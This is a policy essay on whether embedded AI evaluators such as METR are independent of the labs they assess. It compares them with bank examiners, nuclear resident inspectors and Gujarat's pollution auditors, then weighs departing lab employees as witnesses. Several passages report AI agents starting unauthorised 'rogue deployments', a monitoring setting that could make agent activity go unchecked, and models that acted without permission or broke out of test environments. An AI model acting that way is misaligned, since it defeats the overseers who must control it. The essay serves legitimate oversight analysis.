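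AI labs have similar opportunities in their own research. A lab can run a test of dangerous abilities properly but give the model weak tools or too few attempts, so that it seems less capable than it is. It can also make a new model look safer by comparing it with an unusually unsafe old one. A reader who checks only whether the lab ran the test properly will miss both problems. The analogy is strongest for risk reports that labs write about their own models, and weaker for evaluators who take no fee and choose some of the tests.

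### Researchers on the payroll

In 2020 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. She wrote a paper with several co-authors, some of them outside Google, on the risks of large language models, including their energy use, the prejudices in their training text, and readers' tendency to mistake fluent writing for understanding. A manager told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's staff. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google would not meet her conditions she would arrange a date to leave. In early December Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

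Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper did not meet the company's standard for publication. He said the authors sent it for internal review a day before the deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks, and ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the doubts her departure had caused among staff, but did not say the decision was wrong.

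The same month, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics" and had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. This makes Gebru's account more plausible, since it suggests that managers cared about tone as well as accuracy. Gebru's paper still came out in 2021 and became famous, partly because of the dispute, whereas a paper that its authors had quietly softened would have attracted no attention.

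Tom Cunningham, an economist who helped write OpenAI's large study of how people use ChatGPT, made a similar complaint when he left the company in September 2025. Wired reported in December that his parting message to colleagues described a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Wired's unnamed sources said that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do.

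After Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects but also had to build solutions, because it was releasing the technology. A spokesman said the economics team did rigorous work, including on where AI might cause disruption. GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, gives the company's position some support. It compared AI models with professionals from 44 occupations and found that the best models were approaching the experts' quality on many tasks, which is unwelcome news for those professionals but also good publicity for the models.

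Google tried to stop a particular paper, while Cunningham's complaint concerned the team's general direction. Neither researcher accused the company of falsifying data. As in the drug trials, the problem was what the public would get to read. A few disputed departures can't show how common this is, but they suggest that checking a lab's published papers for errors is not enough. Cunningham later joined METR, whose independence from the labs is disputed.

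### The case against METR

When Dario Amodei promised to embed evaluators at Anthropic, he gave METR as an example and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not do that job. Gyges writes polemically and accuses Amodei of lying, but most of the argument rests on facts that readers can check.

METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside if it followed the independence rules for accountants, and suggests that it hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly.

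METR refuses cash from labs but accepts free tokens, the units in which labs sell the use of their models. Gyges estimates that these are worth millions of dollars. Evaluators need to run the models they test, and charging them for it would be odd. Tokens for other research are closer to a gift, and even small gifts may matter. Colette DeJong and colleagues (2016) found that American doctors who had accepted a single meal from a drug company, usually worth less than $20, prescribed the promoted drug more often, although doctors who already liked the drug may have been more likely to accept. METR could publish the retail value of the tokens it receives, or ask donors to pay for them.

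The argument about funders concerns Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation that METR separated from, and some prominent METR staff used to work there. METR has mostly cut the financial tie, but it received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the research organisation RAND. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR, but admits to having no proof.

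This funding link is weaker evidence of bias than the social ties. A donor who holds Anthropic shares gains if the company does well, but Coefficient Giving funds safety research because it worries that AI is dangerous, and it might be pleased if METR found a serious problem. The money also passed through another institution. The connections show how small the field is, which supports the concern about a shared outlook more than the concern about money.

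Gyges's other two objections are about power. METR has about 35 employees, most of whom do not evaluate models, and Anthropic has thousands. A small team relies more on the lab to tell it where to look, though this does not necessarily make it biased. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time, which gives the team a reason to be polite, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. Gyges thinks "capture" is the wrong word for this, because METR was never a regulator and never independent enough for anyone to capture.

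METR has admitted that working relationships influenced its early-2026 report on four companies. It let the companies remove some interesting supporting details without telling readers, because it did not think those details changed its conclusions. It also acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to hold the companies robustly to account.

METR's main finding was still unwelcome to all four companies. It concluded that AI agents inside them plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. So the relationships appear to have affected details but not the central finding. That is encouraging, but METR could only report the influences it had noticed, and cultural capture is hard to notice from the inside.

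### METR's record on Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, so readers can look for a pattern. In the first row, "sabotage" means harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe.

| METR's review | Subject | View of the risk | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed it was low | Anthropic may have been overconfident that the models could not hide their reasoning |
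| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Agreed it was very low, using other evidence | Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Agreed it was low, as a best guess | Anthropic's report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| November 2026 | Automated research by models in use in mid-July | Agreed it was low | The models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

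METR's criticism of Anthropic has become more serious. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the evidence mostly adequate and the redactions reasonable. In May 2026, METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes went further in their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made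 them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have written this. METR has also published results that were awkward for the whole industry, such as its 2025 trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers. It takes no payment from labs and discloses its ties, and Gyges could quote that disclosure as evidence against it.

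METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk in all four reviews. The simplest explanation is that the risk was low, and no catastrophe has happened to suggest otherwise. But a captured evaluator might produce the same record by criticising a lab's reasoning while accepting the conclusion that matters most to its business. A reviewer who called a model too dangerous to use would harm Anthropic's business far more than one who asked for better surveys, and METR has not yet had to decide whether to say that about a model.

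Anthropic also had some control over what readers saw, since it could have vetoed the October review or removed any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it removed nothing, and that its comments led to small changes but altered no conclusions. This speaks well of Anthropic in that case, but a reviewer who knows about a veto may soften a draft before the company sees it, and a record of changes would not show that. For the Mythos 5.1 assessment, METR let Anthropic edit the text itself and then approved the final version.

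Revisions can be hard to interpret even when an evaluator discloses them. METR counted six significant issues in an earlier version of its October 2025 review and three in the final one. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in the meantime, but readers could not compare the two versions of the review. METR handled this better in March 2026, when it published its reviews of both the February and March versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, with an appendix on how they differed (METR, 2026).

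By a rough calculation, October's criticism should reassure a sceptic only partly. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that METR is equally likely to be captured or independent. Given a weak risk report, an independent evaluator might publish criticism that harsh 80% of the time. A captured one might do so 40% of the time, since some criticism makes it look credible and does the lab little harm. After reading the review, the reader should lower the chance of capture from one in two to one in three. The percentages are guesses, but the chance would reach zero only if a captured evaluator never published harsh criticism. Similar reviews would reassure the reader less and less, because an evaluator that had learned how much criticism a lab will tolerate could keep supplying it.

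Other evidence would be more informative. METR could accept Gyges's suggestion and let an accounting firm publish, without naming anyone, how many METR evaluators have close ties to the labs they assess and whether those evaluators stepped aside. Anthropic could give the same unredacted material to a second team that does not work from Constellation or share METR's funders, and let both teams publish their estimates of the risk.

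## What happens when inspectors and secondees work inside the organisations they oversee?

When Dario Amodei promised to embed evaluators at Anthropic, he pointed out that bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Government inspectors have also worked inside American nuclear plants since the 1970s. These officials have been in place for decades, long enough to become too friendly with the people they oversee, and researchers and auditors have studied how well they do the job. The officials have several advantages over AI evaluators.

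Julie Andersen Hill, a bank regulation expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, thinks the roles of bank examiners and AI evaluators are fundamentally different, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. She was mainly concerned with legal powers, but the roles also differ in funding and access.

- **Legal powers.** Supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force a change of managers and, in extreme cases, close it. Embedded evaluators can only investigate and report. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW has tested unreleased models for Anthropic and OpenAI, said that evaluators can make a company decide with the facts in front of it but have no veto.
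- **Public funding.** US bank supervisors live mostly on compulsory fees from banks or, at the Federal Reserve, on the central bank's own income. A bank cannot stop paying because it dislikes an examiner. Evaluators depend on donors, government grants or the labs themselves.
- **Access the bank cannot revoke.** Federal law gives examiners the right to go through a bank's affairs. Anthropic, by contrast, could refuse METR's requests.

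Hill said evaluators look a lot like an internal compliance department if the lab picks them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions. But she acknowledged that bank supervisors have failed to prevent major collapses, and that critics often accuse them of being too close to the banks.

Compulsory fees don't help much if a company can choose its regulator. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. The agency got more than a tenth of its income from its largest client, Washington Mutual, which collapsed in 2008. Congress later abolished the agency.

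### Inside the New York Fed

In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks before the financial crisis. Beim's team interviewed the Fed's staff and found that many were too deferential to banks and reluctant to contradict their bosses. Supervisors often thought they needed a bank's goodwill to get information. One person told the team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up and making it safe for them to do so.

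The New York Fed hired more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined its team at Goldman Sachs in late 2011. Segarra concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She says her superiors pressed her to change this finding, and the Fed dismissed her in May 2012. She had secretly recorded 46 hours of meetings and conversations. ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published excerpts in 2014.

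Some of the recordings concerned a deal in which Goldman helped the Spanish bank Santander look better capitalised. Michael Silva, a senior supervisor on the team, called the deal "legal but shady". The examiners questioned Goldman about it, but not very forcefully. One of them worried afterwards that a harder line might discourage the bank from telling them about such deals in future.

The New York Fed categorically rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it based personnel decisions only on performance. Goldman said it had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest. A judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit, mainly because the Fed guidance she relied on was advisory and not a law or regulation, so the court never decided whether she was right about Goldman.

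The excerpts record what people said at the time, and they fit what Beim had heard from other staff, but they come from one team's meetings and can't show how the Fed treated other banks. The excerpts also show why examiners with legal access still depend on a bank's goodwill, since the Fed could demand any document it wanted but had to know what to ask for.

Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) measured leniency more systematically in "Inconsistent Regulators". Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule, which let the researchers compare their ratings of the same bank. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors seem to have been more lenient partly because they worried about the local economy and partly because they had fewer resources. The researchers found no sign that hopes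 of a job at a bank explained the difference. If two evaluation organisations took turns at the same AI lab, readers could look for a similar difference.

Some supervisors find the problems but don't get the bank to fix them. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. An AI lab could also leave an evaluator's findings unaddressed, and the evaluator would have fewer ways to press for fixes than a bank supervisor has.

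Many agencies rotate examiners to keep them from getting too close to a bank. *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that Congress's audit office again raised concerns about the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which does not require case managers on its supervisory teams to rotate. Governments can also weaken supervision by restricting examiners. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* describes recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap the policies.

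### Living next to the reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) authorised its resident inspector programme in 1977 and expanded it after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. It eventually stationed at least two inspectors at each plant. They live nearby and go in most working days to walk through the plant, watch the control room, check maintenance work and read reports of faults. They are usually the first NRC staff to respond when something goes wrong.

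NRC regulations require plant owners to give resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees, subject to security and safety checks. Owners must also provide an office, and staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. Sam Altman promised evaluators similar access, but a plant owner who refuses it violates federal rules.

The NRC normally limits resident inspectors to seven years at one plant. It also bars its staff from owning shares in the companies they regulate, and has managers visit plants to check that residents remain objective.

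The effect of resident inspectors on safety is hard to measure because the NRC put them at every plant, leaving no comparison group. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio provides some evidence of what they miss. In March 2002, workers there discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick was holding back the high-pressure coolant. Residents had known about boric acid deposits but had not recognised how serious they were. Congress's audit office concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have identified or prevented the damage.

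The NRC's inspector general also found that the agency had let the plant delay a shutdown for inspection, largely to limit its owner's costs. The NRC's chairman disputed this. If the finding is right, the leniency came from senior officials far from the plant, and rotating the resident inspectors would not have prevented it.

Inspectors also differ in what they report. Congress's auditors found in 2013 that, between 2000 and 2012, plants in the NRC's western region had more than two and a half times as many minor violations per reactor as plants in the southeast, but similar rates of serious violations. Western plants may have been slightly worse run, but inspectors probably also disagreed about which minor violations to report. AI evaluators have even fewer settled standards, so they would probably disagree more.

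The nuclear programme shows the value of staying long enough to learn how a place works. During METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic, its evaluator found that changing one setting could make the monitoring system misclassify an AI agent's activity and become much less likely to check it. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. If a newcomer needs three weeks to learn a lab's systems, a six-week visit leaves half the time for finding such flaws, and a one-year visit leaves about 94%.

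Seven years would probably be too long at an AI lab, because an evaluator's technical knowledge would go out of date within months while their friendships with staff would last. A resident inspector's knowledge of a reactor stays useful for years because reactors change slowly.

### Changing who pays the auditor

The best evidence on how to make outside auditors more honest comes from an experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in 2013 as "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms".

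Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the plant's air and water pollution on several visits and sent the regulator a report. But the plant chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported violations might not get hired again.

The researchers took 473 plants in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly selected 233 of them for a new system that ran for two years. The other 240 carried on as before. The new system had four features:

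- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of doing the job properly.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants soon after the auditor and repeated some of the measurements. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

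Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems during the same period reported more truthfully for the plants in the new one. This suggests that the arrangements mattered more than the auditors' characters.

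The plants then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Managers presumably expected the regulator to act on an honest report, since the regulator could order a plant to close or have its water and electricity cut off.

The experiment combined several changes, so it can't show precisely how much each contributed. But the regulator found it convincing enough to bring in random assignment in 2015.

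The same economists later tested whether more inspections would help. "The Value of Regulatory Discretion" (2018) reports that the regulator more than doubled inspections at a randomly chosen group of Gujarat plants, but compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's inspectors had already been using their judgement to visit the plants they suspected of extreme pollution, and the extra visits mostly went to less serious cases. This is a reason to let AI evaluators follow their suspicions rather than keep them to a list of topics agreed in advance.

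### What could AI labs copy?

| Feature of the Gujarat reform | Could it work at AI labs? |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | Partly. There are few labs and few qualified evaluators, but an outside body could draw a team from an approved list for each subject |
| Payment from a central fund | Yes. Labs could pay a compulsory levy based on revenue or computing power |
| Back-checks | Yes for test scores and logs, but much less so for interviews and forecasts |
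| Extra pay for accuracy | Only where a second team can establish the right answer |
| A regulator that can punish | Not under a voluntary agreement. It needs legislation |

Central payment is probably the easiest part to copy. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit AI evaluators and help fund them. Anthropic has favoured a weaker rule. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft that would let labs pay evaluators directly as long as payment did not depend on the results.

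That rule would not have fixed the problem in Gujarat, because plants would still have chosen their auditors.

Randomly assigning evaluators would be harder at AI labs because far fewer people can judge whether a reinforcement learning run has taught a model to deceive than can sample a chimney. Labs would also want to reject an evaluator who had recently worked for a competitor. Charnock and colleagues note that under nuclear treaties, a state can object to individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly to protect industrial secrets. As a similar compromise, an AI lab could object to a small number of evaluators, giving reasons each time.

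In one respect, back-checks are easier for AI models than for factories. A plant's emissions may change between the audit and the back-check, but a lab can store an exact copy of a model, and a second team can run the same tests on it. The second team could not repeat a frank conversation with a lab engineer in the same way.

Back-checks deter false reports better when the penalty is larger and the chance of getting caught is higher. Suppose an evaluator gains *g* from a false report and loses *L* if a back-check exposes it. If the back-checkers examine a share *p* of reports and always spot a false one, the evaluator benefits from lying only when *g* is greater than *pL*. With *p* at 0.2, the penalty must be at least five times the gain to deter lying. In Gujarat, the regulator could threaten to give an auditor's work to somebody else. A government with only three or four capable AI evaluators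 might be reluctant to ban one, so it would need other penalties, such as fines or withholding part of the fee.

### Secondees and people who change sides

Governments need people who understand AI, and many of those people have worked at labs. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety in 2024 at the US AI Safety Institute, which the government later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). People also move from government to labs. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025.

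Former lab staff know things that are hard to learn from published papers, such as which tests researchers distrust and where the records of a failed training run are likely to be. They may also know which of a lab's refusals are reasonable. If a lab says it would take a month to produce some data, an evaluator who used to do that job can tell whether a day would be enough. But they may also regard the habits of their old workplace as normal.

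Secondees raise a further problem because they plan to go back. British accountancy firms used to lend staff to the Treasury to help with tax law. In 2013 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the four largest firms for appearing to use inside knowledge from these secondments to sell tax advice. KPMG staff had advised on new rules for taxing income from patents, and the firm then produced marketing material about the benefits. The firms replied that their staff gave technical help and did not decide policy. That may be true, but a firm still gains valuable knowledge when its staff are present while policy is made. An AI lab that lent an engineer to a government evaluator could similarly learn which tests were coming and how to pass them.

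American law limits some of these arrangements. The main programme for lending staff to federal agencies covers universities, other governments and certain nonprofits but not ordinary companies, so a lab engineer would usually have to become a government employee. Criminal law bars that engineer from working on matters that could affect her finances or those of a company with which she is negotiating a job. After she leaves the government, she can never represent someone else before it on a specific matter in which she was substantially involved.

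Charnock and colleagues add that some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. For up to two years after leaving government, British officials need permission to take some jobs.

Shares are a particular difficulty in AI. When the British government appointed the investor Ian Hogarth to lead its AI taskforce in 2023, it said that he had agreed to sell relevant personal holdings in companies that build large models. A former engineer with shares in a private lab may be unable to sell them quickly. The simplest solution is to keep the engineer off assessments of that lab until the shares are sold, but those assessments will suffer if nobody else understands the lab's systems.

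Researchers who have studied moves between overseers and industry, often called the revolving door, have found evidence of both leniency and skill:

- Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016) studied analysts who left credit rating agencies to join companies they had rated. Before moving, the analysts gave their future employers higher ratings than other agencies did. They did not favour the other companies they rated.
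- Elisabeth Kempf (2020) found that investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts from a rating agency. The prospect of such a job can therefore reward good work, although analysts were also more generous to securities from the bank that later hired them.
- Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers who worked on accounting cases at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Lawyers who later joined private firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively, which fits the idea that they were showing off their skill. There were some signs of leniency in a smaller group.
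- David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) found that more bank regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. This would be odd if banks were mainly rewarding regulators for going easy on them. It makes more sense if banks were hiring people who understood complicated rules.

These findings suggest that the danger is greatest when someone assesses a future employer. But the patent examiners Tabakovic and Wollmann studied also favoured other likely employers, and an AI evaluator may assess every lab that might hire her.

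A ban on working for any lab would deter many of the best candidates. A better rule might require evaluators to wait a year, with pay, before joining a lab they had assessed. Evaluation organisations could also publish how many of their staff move to each lab.

### The SAFE AI Act draft

Several American politicians now want the government to embed people in AI labs. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy sponsor the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Their outline, published on 19 November 2026, proposed safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). States could still pass stricter laws. Targeted News Service carried Beyer's announcement of the full discussion draft on 2 December.

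Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. The two rival bills would rely on independent organisations for this work. Under the SAFE AI Act, models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improved and require a set level of human oversight.

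This would give evaluators much of what Hill said they lacked. It would also cover unreleased models, like those that broke into Hugging Face.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) similarly proposes teams of federal examiners with full access to labs' facilities and models. They would deal only with national security and stay out of content moderation and business decisions. That limit might win political support, but it could be hard to apply because some business decisions, such as releasing a model before the safety team has finished testing it, are also security risks.

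Government evaluators could still be too close to the labs, as Beim found at the New York Fed, and politicians could also put pressure on them. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the US centre for AI safety, named in the article as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), have been reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the centre's independence. An administration that wanted a favoured company to release a model quickly might pressure the people testing it. Congress could reduce this risk by giving the centre's director a fixed term and requiring evaluators to send their findings to Congress as well as to the Commerce Secretary.

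Hiring would also be a problem, because the new evaluators would need the same skills as lab staff, and labs pay far more than the civil service. Congress already lets bank regulators pay above ordinary government rates, and it could do the same for AI evaluators.

As of early December 2026, the SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, Maloy, and its sponsors are still asking for comments. The current Congress ends in early January, so the bill will almost certainly have to pass in the next one. Hashim and colleagues consider the timetable the draft's biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If it became law in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028.

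The White House is moving faster, and its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If developers can choose these auditors and pay them directly, the arrangement will be much the same as the one Gujarat's factories had before the experiment.

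## How reliable are former employees as witnesses?

Governments hire former lab staff partly for what they know about labs. Journalists, legislators and courts want this knowledge too and usually get it from resignation statements, interviews and sworn testimony. There is now plenty of this material. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counts at least five notable exits or mass warnings over safety at frontier labs since 2023, beginning with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google.

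### What leaving changes

A lab cannot dismiss or demote someone who has already left, and that person no longer has to work alongside the colleagues they criticise. Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI.

Other pressures continue after employees leave. Those who keep their shares lose money if their criticism lowers the lab's value, and NDAs still apply. A new employer may also compete with the old one. Jan Leike wrote on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 that its safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and The American Bazaar notes that he now leads safety research at Anthropic. Anything he says about OpenAI today comes from a competitor's employee, though that does not make his complaint false. Some former employees are angry with a manager, while others still have friends at the lab and play down what they saw.

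NDAs also affect what former employees talk about. A former employee can criticize a lab's culture without revealing a secret, but might reveal one by describing a particular incident. Resignation statements therefore tend to contain many opinions and predictions but few specific events, even when the writer witnessed many.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, warned in February 2026 that "the world is in peril". According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he did not specify why he was leaving, so readers have almost nothing to check. In the same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising strategy. Readers can follow up her complaint by looking at the adverts, which will be public.

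A former employee's knowledge also goes out of date. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in spring 2024, and the company has since replaced the models he knew. Friends still at the company may keep a former employee informed, but that information is second-hand.

### Who leaves and who stays

People who leave a lab may differ from those who stay. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune that nearly half of OpenAI's researchers on the long-term risks of AI had left within months. If the more worried researchers left, the remaining staff would be less worried than the original team. But worried people sometimes stay because they think they can do some good, and less worried colleagues sometimes leave for better offers.

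Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, 30 of whom are seriously worried about the lab and 70 of whom are not. In both cases below, 17 researchers leave.

| | The worried leave more readily | The reassured leave more readily |
|---|---|---|
| People who leave | 10 worried, 7 reassured | 3 worried, 14 reassured |
| Worried share of leavers | 59% | 18% |
| Worried share of the 83 who stay | 24% | 33% |

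The true share at the start was 30%, so an outsider who asked only leavers would be badly wrong in either case. The public would not hear from all the leavers either, because someone who quits in alarm is more likely to write about it than someone who quits for a better salary. In both cases the public would probably hear a few warnings and no reassurance, and could not tell which case had happened.

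There is good evidence that many worried people stay at frontier labs. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development deliberately. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton, who left that August, writes that many of the worried people who stay feel trapped in a race, because if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. So outsiders should not assume that current staff who say nothing in public are content.

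### Three departures

Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, Piper (2024) reported that Kokotajlo had stopped trusting the company to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. He refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, even though he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take them away.

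OpenAI's documents confirmed Kokotajlo's account of the exit terms, but his other claims are harder to assess. In Fortune (2024), he described a "chilling effect" on researchers who tried to publish work about the risks of AGI, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. Tom Cunningham, who worked on a different team, made a similar complaint about the company's economic research in 2025. Kokotajlo also suspected that others had left because they shared his fear that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and unready for it. This was a guess about their motives, and he acknowledged that he could not speak for all of them.

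Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his statement, which accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press privately admit they are afraid.

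Coxon was well placed to hear what researchers said to one another and to see how fast models were improving, but less well placed to judge how Anthropic makes safety decisions, since he had worked there for only four months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. He worried that it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. Many readers of his original post would have assumed that he had already seen this happen.

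Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied publicly that Coxon was right about what staff believe. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as adding that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned.

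These replies are strong evidence that Coxon did not invent his colleagues' fears, but weaker evidence of how common those fears are, because people who chose a career in AI safety are probably more worried than the sales team. Lichtenberg's article lists Benton among the Anthropic researchers who supported Coxon, but Benton says he had left about two weeks earlier. Hubinger used to be Benton's manager, so their views may have influenced each other. The forecasts also cover different periods, since Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, about four years away, and Hubinger gave a figure for the next ten years.

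Neither company accepts that it is acting irresponsibly. Nolan reports that executives at both have denied that safety and capability inherently conflict, arguing that more powerful models usually follow users' intentions better. Both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models acted without permission. Huamani (2026) describes how the companies themselves disclosed that models had broken out of test environments. So the incidents are not in dispute, though people still disagree about how much they reveal about the companies.

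David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he had written the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years, so he had seen OpenAI's habits over a much longer period than Coxon had seen Anthropic's.

David Robinson argued that OpenAI relies on trial and error, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as its models become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear plants, which use layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He repeated on the radio that the culture was broken (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

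OpenAI answered that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Even if all of this is true, it doesn't contradict Robinson, who thought the company's improvements came too late, after each failure. A better point in OpenAI's favour is that it had just shelved the launch of a model that failed its safety tests, which a company that cared only about speed would not have done.

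Readers can also check Robinson's essay against the public reports he wrote while OpenAI was paying him. They could look for launches where he described the safeguards as adequate and ask what he has learned since. His essay would be more convincing if the reports already contained careful warnings. If they did not, he could explain whether he had changed his mind or someone had edited the warnings out.

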